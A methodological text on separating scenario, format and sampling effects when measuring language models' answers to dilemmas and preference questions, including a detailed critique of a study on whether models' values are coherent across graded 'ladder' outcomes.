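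Identical options measure the position effect directly. If both are "You receive $3,000", then v is zero and the log-odds of the first answer equal γ. Both readings predict "A", so this test alone can't separate them, but it shows how large a bonus the bias should withstand. If γ is 4 here but the model switches to the improved option after a bonus worth 0.5, it isn't showing the simple additive bias in the formula. Its use of "A" looks more like a way to break exact ties. Options without any content, such as two blank lines, are less reliable because the model may treat them as an error. The position effect can also depend on the quality of the options, so the researcher should repeat the measurement with options as good or as bad as those in the main study.

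## Splitting the variation in answers among scenario, format and chance

The tests so far change one feature of a question, usually the order of its options, and check whether the answer changes. Answers also differ between scenarios, between wordings, and between repeats of an identical prompt. A crossed design measures all of this variation together. The researcher writes S scenarios and F format variants, presents every scenario in every format, and repeats each combination R times in fresh conversations. With 20 scenarios, 4 formats and 10 repeats, this takes 800 answers.

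Suppose a study shows each dilemma in only one format, with the cautious action under "A" in half of them. A model that always answers "A" will choose caution in those dilemmas and risk in the others, with no variation between repeats. Its answers would seem to depend entirely on the scenario. Presenting every dilemma in both orders would reveal that the model always answers "A".

### The variance split

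Let Y be 1 if the model chooses a particular kind of content, such as the cautious action, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that Y is 1 in scenario s and format f is p_sf. Averaging this over formats gives p_s for each scenario, averaging it over scenarios gives p_f for each format, and the overall average is p. The distance between any answer and the overall average then has four parts:

Y − p = (p_s − p) + (p_f − p) + (p_sf − p_s − p_f + p) + (Y − p_sf)

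Squaring both sides and averaging over the whole design gives the variance. The products of different parts average to zero because the design is balanced, so only the squares remain:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Scenario | average of (p_s − p)² |
| Format | average of (p_f − p)² |
| Interaction | average of (p_sf − p_s − p_f + p)² |
| Repeat-to-repeat noise | average of p_sf(1 − p_sf) |
| Total | p(1 − p) |

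The total can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The interaction is large when changing the format affects some scenarios more than others, or affects them in opposite directions.

Suppose a model recommends caution in a dangerous scenario with probability 0.9 in one format and 0.7 in the other, and in a safe scenario with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.55, so the total variance is 0.2475. The scenario averages are 0.8 and 0.3, each 0.25 away from 0.55, which gives a scenario variance of 0.0625. The same calculation gives 0.0225 for format and 0.0025 for the interaction, and the remaining 0.16 is due to chance. Scenario accounts for 25% of this model's variation, format for 9%, and chance for 65%.

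Researchers work with observed shares instead of true probabilities, so some of the chance variation ends up in the other terms. If a fair coin decides the answers to 20 scenarios in two formats, with five repeats of each combination, every scenario average is based on ten tosses. These averages will have a variance of about 0.024, nearly a tenth of the total, even though the scenarios have no effect. Standard analysis of variance estimates this excess from the differences between repeats and subtracts it. The correction needs at least two repeats per combination of scenario and format, and the repeats must be random samples, which rules out temperature zero.

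### Four respondents with different sources of variation

Suppose half of the scenarios call for caution, and each scenario appears twice, once with the cautious action under "A" and once with it under "B". The table shows how the variation in answers splits among scenario, format and chance for four invented respondents.

| Respondent | Scenario | Format | Interaction | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
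| Follows the scenario | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always picks "A" | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always recommends caution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A study that published only the total variance would make the scenario-follower, the letter habit and the coin look the same.

The term that captures the letter habit depends on how the researcher defines the formats. In the table, a format means "cautious action under A" or "cautious action under B". If the formats are instead "original order" and "reversed order", and the original order puts the cautious action under A in half of the scenarios, the habit produces 50% caution in both formats, and the whole 0.25 appears as interaction. A researcher who finds a large interaction should therefore recode the formats by the letter of the cautious action before looking for a subtler explanation.

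If a respondent always recommends caution, its answers have no variance, so each share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. More repeats and formats won't show whether the respondent is following a sound rule or recommends caution whatever it reads, because the answer will be the same either way. To find out, the researcher needs new scenarios in which caution is pointless, such as whether to wear a helmet while reading a book.

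### Mutual information for unordered answers

Variance requires numbers, and some answers have no natural order. A model asked about a colleague's theft might say to report it, to talk to the colleague, or to do nothing. Mutual information measures how much knowing the scenario reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H(Y) is the entropy of all answers pooled together, and H(Y | S) is the average entropy of the answers within a scenario. The result is zero if the answers have the same distribution in every scenario. In a balanced crossed design, the pooled entropy splits in much the same way as the variance:

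H(Y) = I(S; Y) + I(F; Y) + I(S; F | Y) + H(Y | S, F)

The terms correspond to scenario, format, interaction and noise, though the two interaction terms can differ somewhat in size. The scenario-follower, the letter habit and the coin each have a total of 1 bit, in the same column of the table as their 0.25. For the constant recommendation of caution, every term is zero. The worked example with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 has a pooled entropy of 0.99 bits, with 0.19 from scenario, 0.07 from format, 0.03 from the interaction and 0.70 from noise.

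Small samples inflate mutual information too. If coin flips determine the answers to 20 scenarios, with ten answers each, the estimated mutual information between answer and scenario will be about 0.07 bits, even though the true value is zero. Shuffling the answers among scenarios many times and recalculating shows how much chance alone produces. Neither mutual information nor the variance split measures whether the answers change in a sensible direction. A model that recommends caution only in the safe scenarios gets the same score as one that recommends it only in the dangerous ones.

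Mutual information also ignores the order of points on a rating scale, so a shift from 1 to 2 counts as much as a shift from 1 to 5. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, avoid this by measuring how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one answer distribution into another. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels, giving 625 prompts for each persona and item. The personas take the place of scenarios here, since they should decide the answer.

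The study covered 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On a 44-item personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, two equivalent prompts gave answers that differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. For a substantial share of items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more variation than the personas did. Task instructions and option labels mattered most. The persona's share grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, rewording still explained more variation than the personas for some items. The personas came from a general dataset, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain too little about personality to determine the answers, which would make the share due to format look larger.

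A low format effect can also mean that a model isn't processing parts of the prompt. Some changes of format barely affected Llama 3.2 1B, but the personas explained almost none of its variation either. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't processing those parts of the prompt. Interpreting a format effect therefore requires comparing it with the scenario or persona effect from the same model.

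### Action likelihood and consistency across question forms

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed an early set of measures for separating a model's uncertainty from its sensitivity to wording. The action likelihood is the total probability of all replies that choose a given action. They estimate it by sampling replies and counting how many choose the action. The action entropy is the entropy of these likelihoods for a single question form. The marginal action likelihood is the average of the likelihoods over all forms, which is the probability that the model chooses the action when the question form is selected at random.

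Two further measures indicate why the averaged choice is uncertain. QF-E is the average of the action entropies, each calculated within one form. QF-C, or question-form consistency, is one minus the average divergence between each form's distribution and the distribution averaged over forms:

QF-C = 1 − average over forms of KL(p_form ‖ p_average)

KL is the divergence used earlier to compare models with the census. With equal weights on the forms, the average divergence equals the entropy of the averaged distribution minus QF-E, so

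entropy of the averaged distribution = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

For one scenario, 1 − QF-C is the mutual information between form and answer, and QF-E is the remaining noise. A respondent that always takes the first-listed action has a QF-E of 0 and a QF-C of 0, while one that answers by coin flip has a QF-E of 1 and a QF-C of 1. Averaged over forms, both respondents' answers have an entropy of 1 bit, which comes entirely from the form for the first respondent and entirely from chance for the second.

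Both measures are calculated within a single scenario, so they leave out the scenario term. A respondent whose answers depend only on the scenario and a respondent that always recommends caution both get a QF-E of 0 and a QF-C of 1 in every scenario. To tell them apart, a researcher must also check how much the marginal action likelihood varies between scenarios.

Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither action was clearly preferable, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. Each model answered every form five times in the clear scenarios and ten times in the ambiguous ones, at temperature 1.

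Most models chose the preferable action in the clear scenarios. Six of the smallest models were much less certain, for two reasons. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were confident within each form but changed their answers with the template and the order of the actions. The small models from Google and BigScience were consistent across forms but uncertain within each one, so their answers were closer to random choice.

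In the ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, but seven usually favored one action, with an average entropy equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. The marginal action likelihoods of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. This agreement is evidence that the scenarios affected their answers, because a model whose likelihoods were the same in every scenario would have no correlation with the others. That includes a model that always chose the option in the same position, which would average to 50% in every scenario.

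The split depends on how answers are coded. In every clear scenario, the dataset labels the preferable action "Action 1", whatever the order on the screen. A model that always chose sensibly would therefore have no variance in this coding, just like a model with a fixed rule. When the researcher knows the right answers, the share of sensible choices is the better measure.

Two details of the method could affect the results. If a model gave no valid answer to a form, Scherrer and colleagues set its likelihood to 0.5, so a model that always refuses is scored as if it answered by coin toss. The small number of repeats also lowers QF-C. With ten answers per form, a model answering by fair coin toss would score about 0.94 instead of 1, and with five, about 0.86. Both are well above the study's consistency threshold of 0.6, so sampling error probably didn't create the inconsistent group.

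*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a later study, uses the marginal action likelihood for models and adds a human comparison on ambiguous scenarios. In a regression on the log-odds of breaking a moral rule, the spread was 1.25 between scenarios and 0.55 between participants. People's answers therefore varied more by scenario than by participant, even though the researchers had selected the scenarios for ambiguity. A model whose answers barely differed between such scenarios would be unlike this human sample.

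### Format effects and differences between cultures

Some studies describe a model as culturally closer to one country than another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such a description would still hold when the format changed. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with answers from 15 countries, and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the four-point scale, and separately asked for the option's text instead of its number.

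The benchmark was the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the original scale. Changing the format often had a larger effect than this. A researcher could therefore find that a model resembles one country, reverse the answer options, and find that it resembles another.

This comparison uses the average answer over all questions. As with position effects, changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so the true sensitivity to format may be greater. But the benchmark also does not measure how much the models' answers varied between questions. A model could give very different answers about religion and trade, with scenario and format effects both larger than 0.114. The result is stronger evidence against claims about which country a model resembles than against the claim that the model responds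 to the questions.

Khan and colleagues also had models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair had the same content but different cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The table shows the smallest and largest effect of each of four changes in method across six cultural dimensions.

| Change in method | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
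| Scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Rating the letters together or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 0.015 | 0.770 |

Khan and colleagues treat all four as changes that shouldn't matter. That assumption is easiest to accept for the number of points on the scale, which had the smallest effects. A hiring manager and an applicant could reasonably look for different things in a letter, and giving reasons may lead to a more considered judgement. The largest numbers in the table may therefore partly reflect legitimate changes in judgement.

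In a final experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues read this as a sign that the model values the lives equally when it has a neutral option. But GPT-4o might choose the midpoint for any comparison of lives, and ruling that out would require a question with an obvious answer, such as one life against a thousand.

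### When the choice of model matters more

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. In their main experiment, a model reads a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 possible destinations, then writes a probability for each. The researchers compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions with no destination in common.

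| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 405B | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B and 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B and 405B | 0.36 |
| Travellers of different ages | 0.33 |
| Departure from a regional airport or a hub | 0.31 |
| Travellers with different education | 0.26 |
| With or without a traveller description | 0.13 |
| Summer or winter | 0.10 |

The prompt changes in this table alter the facts of the situation, so they count as scenario variation, and a good model of travellers should respond to them. Huang and colleagues also tested format changes, using five paraphrases and 15 orders of the airport list, but reported the results on a different scale. Summary figures such as the entropy and the number of destinations varied by roughly 10% on average. These figures could stay the same even if the model switched to different destinations. Chicago O'Hare was among the top five destinations in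 all 15 orders, which is some evidence against such switching.

Noise between repeated runs weakens part of the comparison between models. When the 8B model received the same prompt repeatedly, its distributions differed from one another by 0.48 on average, about as much as they differed from those of the larger models. This noise was only 0.17 for the 70B model and 0.15 for the 405B model. The distributions of these two models differed from each other by 0.36, well above their noise, which is better evidence of a real difference. But the confidence interval for that difference overlaps with those for age and departure airport, and Huang and colleagues accept that they can't rank the three effects.

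The two findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. Khan and colleagues compare format effects within a model with differences between human populations, while Huang and colleagues compare differences between models with the effects of changing the prompt. If countries differed by 0.1 on some measure, formats by 0.15 and models by 0.3, format would matter more than culture, and the choice of model would matter more than format.

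A difference between the tasks probably also contributes to the results. If a model habitually answers "1", reversing a four-point scale changes its recorded opinion from one extreme to the other. Reordering 300 airports has no such effect on a model that spreads its probabilities over dozens of them. Neither study shows how much format would matter in the other's task, so researchers have to measure this in the format they intend to use.

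### What ten identical answers establish

Researchers often use about ten repeats. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) propose ten independent samples per model in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, citing earlier work in which most gains in stability came within the first five to ten samples. The models they tested answered consistently across these runs, but their answers still differed systematically from those of security experts.

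If a model gives any other answer with probability q, the chance of n independent answers all being the usual one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten answers, the bound is 25.9%. A model that departs from its usual answer about a quarter of the time would still give ten identical answers in one out of twenty runs of the experiment. The bound falls to 13.9% with 20 answers, 4.9% with 60 and 1.0% with 300. For larger samples, it is close to 3/n, where n is the number of answers.

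The problem grows when a study counts how many questions have a constant answer. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time on every question, all ten repeats will still match on about 35% of the questions. The study could then report that a third of the answers were completely fixed, but that figure would depend more on the number of repeats than on the model.

The bound applies only to the prompt that the researcher repeated, and a different wording can produce a very different result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied features such as company names, tool names and sentence structure in an insider-trading scenario, while leaving the decision unchanged. It sampled each variant 300 times, which keeps the standard error below 3 percentage points. Across the variants, the results spread over 70.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 71.3 for Mistral Small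 3.2.

### Repeats, formats and scenarios

The variance split explains why repeats can't make up for a lack of formats or scenarios. Suppose the researcher draws scenarios and formats at random from larger sets and calculates the average answer. The variance of that average is

V_scenario / S + V_format / F + V_interaction / (S × F) + V_noise / (S × F × R)

where each V is the variance from that source. Only the last term contains R. The table below uses the variances from the worked example (0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.16).

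| Scenarios × formats × repeats | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 × 10 | 200 | 0.163 |
| 20 × 1 × 100 | 2,000 | 0.161 |
| 100 × 1 × 2 | 200 | 0.155 |
| 20 × 5 × 2 | 200 | 0.092 |
| 40 × 5 × 1 | 200 | 0.083 |

Collecting ten times as many repeats barely reduces the error, whereas using five formats nearly halves it without requiring more answers. Treating the 200 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.035, less than a quarter of the correct value.

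Extra repeats are even less useful when a model hardly varies between them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the entropy over repeated moral verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. The study measured this before changing the scenarios, to distinguish changes in the verdict from sampling noise. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few repeats are enough to do that.

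Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller version of the formula to allocate a fixed number of calls. He tested it on a knowledge benchmark, where he could check the estimates against an answer key. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls first for new questions and then for new wordings. In that dataset, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated score, and wording for 2.7%.

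The best use of calls depends on the task. When models graded other models' replies for safety, Messing found that the choice of grading model contributed 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording less than 0.5%. In other measurements, the surrounding text matters far more than the number of items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, which read a property from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. One such measurement had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper estimates that unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited surrounding prompts would raise it to 0.541.

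Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which source dominates before running the full study. If the model gives the same content throughout the pilot, all the estimated variances are zero, and the formula will give one answer as enough. The researcher should then use the calls for scenarios that ought to produce a different answer. The bound from the previous section also applies to scenarios. If a model gives the same recommendation in ten scenarios drawn at random from a set, it could still recommend something else in up to 26% of that set, however many times it answered each of the ten.

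## Whether the answer follows the scenario

When a model recommends caution in every scenario, the researcher has to change the facts that should decide the answer and see whether the answer changes. They can reverse the scenario, alter a few decisive words, increase one feature step by step, or remove the scenario.

### Four ways to change the content

Suppose a model always advises a hiker to turn back. It may have a firm preference for safety, or "turn back" may be a fixed output. The two explanations make different predictions:

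| Change | Example | Firm preference for safety | Fixed "turn back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scenario | The storm is behind the hiker and the shelter is ahead | "Go on" | "Turn back" |
| Minimal pair | "The path ahead is now safe" becomes "The path ahead is not safe" | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Graded increase | The chance of a storm ahead rises from 0% to 100% | "Turn back" becomes more common | The share of "turn back" is flat |
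| Blank scenario | The prompt says nothing about weather or path | No strong leaning, or a request for facts | "Turn back" as often as before |

Reversals are easiest to score when the answer is a number. *OptimismBench* (2026) has models estimate probabilities in 60 scenarios, using pairs of questions that differ only in wording such as "passes" and "does not pass". The two estimates should add up to 100%. A model that answers 70% to everything gets a sum of 140% and fails, but one that answers 50% to everything passes. Scenarios with near-certain answers would expose the constant 50%, but the benchmark leaves them out. Its designers also reviewed pairs for uneven wording if the sum was off by more than 20 points on average across all models. This is sensible quality control, but it could also remove questions on which all the models share a real bias.

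Minimal pairs test whether a model's answer changes when a few words change the meaning of a scenario. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research so that their meaning changed a lot. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which becomes "to shave him". In another, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, which becomes before buying food for their children. People's average rating of paying the debts first fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. A single pair can't rule out that the model consistently favors paying debts at any cost, and GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model. But its ratings are what one would expect from a model that responds to the general look of a sentence.

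Trivial edits to a scenario provide a baseline for how often a model's answers change when they shouldn't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes instructions for making such edits, such as removing one background sentence or changing the weather, while altering no more than about 10% of the text. If a model follows the content, its answers will change often after edits that should change the answer and rarely after trivial ones. If its answers are noisy, they will change about equally often after both kinds of edit, and if its output is fixed, they won't change after either.

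To test a model with graded increases, the researcher needs a feature with a clear direction, such as the intensity of pain or pleasure. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), nine models played a game in which they picked a number from 1 to 3 and received that many points. In one version, picking 2 also brought a stipulated pleasure of varying intensity. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) attaches pain to picking 3, either on a scale from 1 to 10 or in eight verbal steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model that weighs points against pain should stop picking 3 at some intensity. If it always picks 3, it may just be obeying the prompt, which tells it to maximise points. If it never picks 3, it may have an absolute rule against pain or a habit of picking 2. A version with no pain can distinguish the rule from the habit, because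 a model that was only avoiding pain would then pick 3.

Descriptions often get longer as a feature increases, and length alone can affect the answer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a longer description of a hotel room's harbour view nearly doubled the price inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Shortening the description of club access roughly halved its inferred price.

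A blank scenario shows how the model answers without any facts. If it answers "turn back" 80% of the time, then the same rate in a storm scenario is no evidence that the storm affected the answer. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports a similar test on simulated survey respondents. Removing all background information raised the divergence between simulated and real answers from 0.024 to 0.042, so the backgrounds had affected the answers. In a second test, which changed only the country in the description, 72.4% of the resulting changes larger than 0.02 went in the same direction as the real difference between the countries. The second test matters because a model's answers could change with every change in the prompt and still move in the wrong direction.

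A blank can also change the question. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models money in return for inconveniences such as waiting. When the wait was zero, models often explained that the offer seemed suspicious. Removing the inconvenience gave them a new reason to refuse what should have been the easiest offer to accept.

### The ladder study

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used graded increases to test the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that large models have coherent values. They argue that the real test of coherence is whether preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B.

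*Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from the earlier study and expanded each into seven tiers, with the original at tier 4, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. In an example from the slides, tier 4 is "A human is happy for ten minutes", tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and tier 7 is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new tiers, and people checked them and revised 35 ladders. GPT-5.5 then tested 146 ladders in three ways. A ladder passed the first test if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of comparisons, and the second if it put all seven tiers in exactly the right order. In the third, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. The third test was lenient because the researchers kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results, along with the only 9 that passed outright.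 100 ladders passed all three tests.

Each of 16 model configurations then chose between the statement at each tier and each of 30 fixed comparison statements. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times at temperature zero, ten times in each order, and recorded the win rate, the share of choices that went to the ladder statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per tier, for a total of 3,000 curves per configuration. The models also chose between tiers of the same ladder.

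The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never decrease from one tier to the next. Two further measures are meant to show whether a curve that fails this test still has a trend. Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that moves in only one direction, and R² is the share of the original curve's variation that this fit reproduces. Ajayi and colleagues fit both a rising and a falling curve and keep the better fit. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares individual choices from different tiers. It counts how often the model chose the ladder statement at the higher tier but not at the lower one, and checks whether this happened more often than expected by chance.

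The researchers also tested whether the tiers help predict new choices. They fitted a model to 80% of the pairs, using the tier number and the comparison statement, and predicted the other 20%. They scored the predictions with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random choice for the ladder statement above a random choice against that statement. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with 200 random shuffles of the tier numbers. The average AUC was 0.918 with the real tiers and 0.664 with shuffled ones. The baseline is above 0.5 because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others, which helps prediction even without the tiers. About 95% of ladders did significantly better than their shuffled versions.

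The table gives the main results, with reasoning off and then on where the researchers tested both.

| Model | Curves that never decrease | Curves with a significant rise | Isotonic R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 0.930 → 0.955 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 0.957 → 0.955 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 0.965 → 0.958 |
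| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.932 → 0.962 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.880 → 0.914 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.853 → 0.928 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% | 0.964 |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | 77.2% | 0.932 |

When models compared the tiers of a ladder directly, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at keeping that order when they compared the tiers with an outside alternative. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed. They also find no steady improvement with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and suggest that reasoning matters more than size.

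### Flat curves, ties and small dips

A model that always answers "A" would have a win rate of 0.5 at every tier. Because this flat curve never decreases, the model would score 100% on strict monotonicity, well above every model in the study. The invented curves below show how this and other cases score on the three measures.

| Win rates from tier 1 to tier 7 | Never decreases? | Significant rise? | Isotonic R² |
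|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | No | Undefined |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No | Undefined |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.41, 0.55, 0.66, 0.78 | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | No | No | 1.00 |

No tested chat model always answered "A". That would have given an accuracy of 50% in the direct comparisons between tiers, and the lowest accuracy was 90.8%. But flat curves clearly contributed to the results. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves that never decrease and the lowest share with a significant rise. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curve was flat.

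Since 80.1% of the curves never decrease and only 58.0% rise significantly, at least 22.1% never decrease but have no significant rise. These curves must be almost completely flat. At temperature zero the ten answers in each order are usually identical, so most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1. The test treats the 20 answers as independent, so in its standard version even a single rise from 0 to 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.005 or less. More than a quarter of the curves that Opus passed therefore show little or no response to the ladder.

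Requiring a curve to pass both tests would change the ranking. For Opus with reasoning, at most 58.0% of curves can pass both. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, the two percentages sum to 158.6%, so at least 58.6% of curves must pass both. The minimum for Nemotron without reasoning is 61.5%. GLM and Nemotron would both overtake Opus, but this alone wouldn't make them more coherent, since a flat curve can have a good explanation.

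The base model shows the opposite pattern, with 10.1% of curves never decreasing and 87.4% rising significantly. Small dips are a better explanation than the one in the paper's appendix, which is a strong trend in the wrong direction. Most of the curves can't have such a trend, because the Jonckheere–Terpstra test was set up to detect only increases. The researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities instead of written letters. If they used these probabilities as win rates, exact ties would be very rare, and a fall from 0.42 to 0.41 would be enough for a curve to count as decreasing. The isotonic R² of 0.964 fits this explanation, since large dips would have lowered it. Even 10.1% is far above chance, because seven different numbers in random order would steadily increase only once in 5,040 times.

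Chat models benefit from ties because two tiers with the same win rate count as correctly ordered. The gap between the base model and the others therefore reflects differences in both training and scoring. The slides present the base model's result as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and later training selects among them. To support that view, the researchers would first have to score a base model and a chat model the same way.

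The appendices define three measures that would help with small dips: a rank correlation that allows for ties, a test that resamples the choices to check whether a dip could be chance, and a count of only the dips with non-overlapping confidence intervals. But the results tables give no values for any of them. They also wouldn't solve the problem of flat curves, since the rank correlation is undefined for a flat curve, and resampling a curve of all ones always gives all ones. A reader would need to know how many curves are completely flat, and whether they lie at 0, 0.5 or 1.

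A dip also doesn't always show the incoherence the study describes. Ajayi and colleagues are interested in circles, in which a model prefers tier 4 to tier 3, tier 3 to the alternative, and the alternative to tier 4. A dip can produce a circle only if the win rate falls from above one half to below it. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the model still prefers both tiers to the alternative.

Wording may cause some dips. In the slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compares each tier of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator, and happiness's win rate falls between tiers 3 and 4 and again between tiers 6 and 7. Tier 4 is the original seven-word sentence, while tier 3 describes a milder happiness in 22 words. If longer descriptions make an outcome more attractive, as they did for the harbour view, we would expect a dip at tier 4. Length doesn't explain the second dip, because tier 7 has the longest description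 of all.

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models tested with and without it, but lowered the share of significant rises in all six. Some of the apparent gain in coherence could therefore come from flatter curves. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the share of curves passing both tests still rose, from at most 25.3% without reasoning to at least 35.0% with it. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the published figures aren't enough to tell whether that share rose.

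In the study's comparison of topics, strict monotonicity was low for religion (one ladder) and personal freedom (three ladders) and high for "life and species" (four ladders). The researchers link this pattern to disagreement in the training data, but with so few ladders, the differences could easily come from the particular statements chosen.

### Insensitivity and saturation

A flat curve can mean that the model ignores the feature. It can also mean saturation, where the alternative is so much better or worse that changing the feature's tier doesn't change the answer. For example, a person who would choose saving a life over ten minutes of happiness, however intense, can still care how happy people are.

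Suppose that, in the basic utility model, one language model's score for the ladder statement rises by 0.5 per tier, from −1.5 at tier 1 to 1.5 at tier 7. A second language model's score is 0 at every tier. The table shows their win rates against three alternatives.

| Score of the alternative | Sensitive model: tiers 1, 4, 7 | Insensitive model: tiers 1, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (far better) | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.1% | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% |
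| 0 (well matched) | 18%, 50%, 82% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| −6 (far worse) | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The sensitive model has a 58% chance of never choosing the ladder statement in 140 trials against the far better alternative, even at temperature 1. The well-matched alternative easily separates the two models. At temperature zero, the sensitive model's curve would be a step instead of a gradual rise, but the step would still appear only if the alternative's score fell within the ladder's range.

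Saturation probably explains many of Opus's flat curves. Opus did distinguish the tiers, preferring the higher one in 98.2% of direct comparisons. Its AUC with shuffled tiers was about 0.76 with or without reasoning, the highest in the study, so the comparison statement alone predicted its choices unusually well. We would expect this if some statements nearly always won and others nearly always lost. All ladders faced the same 30 statements, so many pairs were bound to be badly matched.

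A researcher can find a well-matched alternative by piloting a range of prices. *Cash or Comfort?* varied a payment in 100 steps from €0.10 to €1,000 and looked for the amount at which a model accepted half the time. For a ladder, the researcher would offer tier 4 against different sums and use the one that divides the choices most evenly. The researcher has to check each order separately, to rule out a model that always picks the same letter. If the curve is still flat against a matched alternative, saturation is no longer a good explanation. The researcher must then distinguish insensitivity from a position bias that outweighs the effect of the steps, for example by using larger steps.

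Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, adapted a survey in which American households voted on policies to improve water quality, each paid for by an annual tax for five years. Six models advised a household whether to vote yes or no at ten tax levels between $20 and $3,000, with ten runs of each question. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 runs of the first round. At a tax of $3,000, GPT-4o mini still recommended "yes" in 87% of runs, while the share fell to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra and to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.

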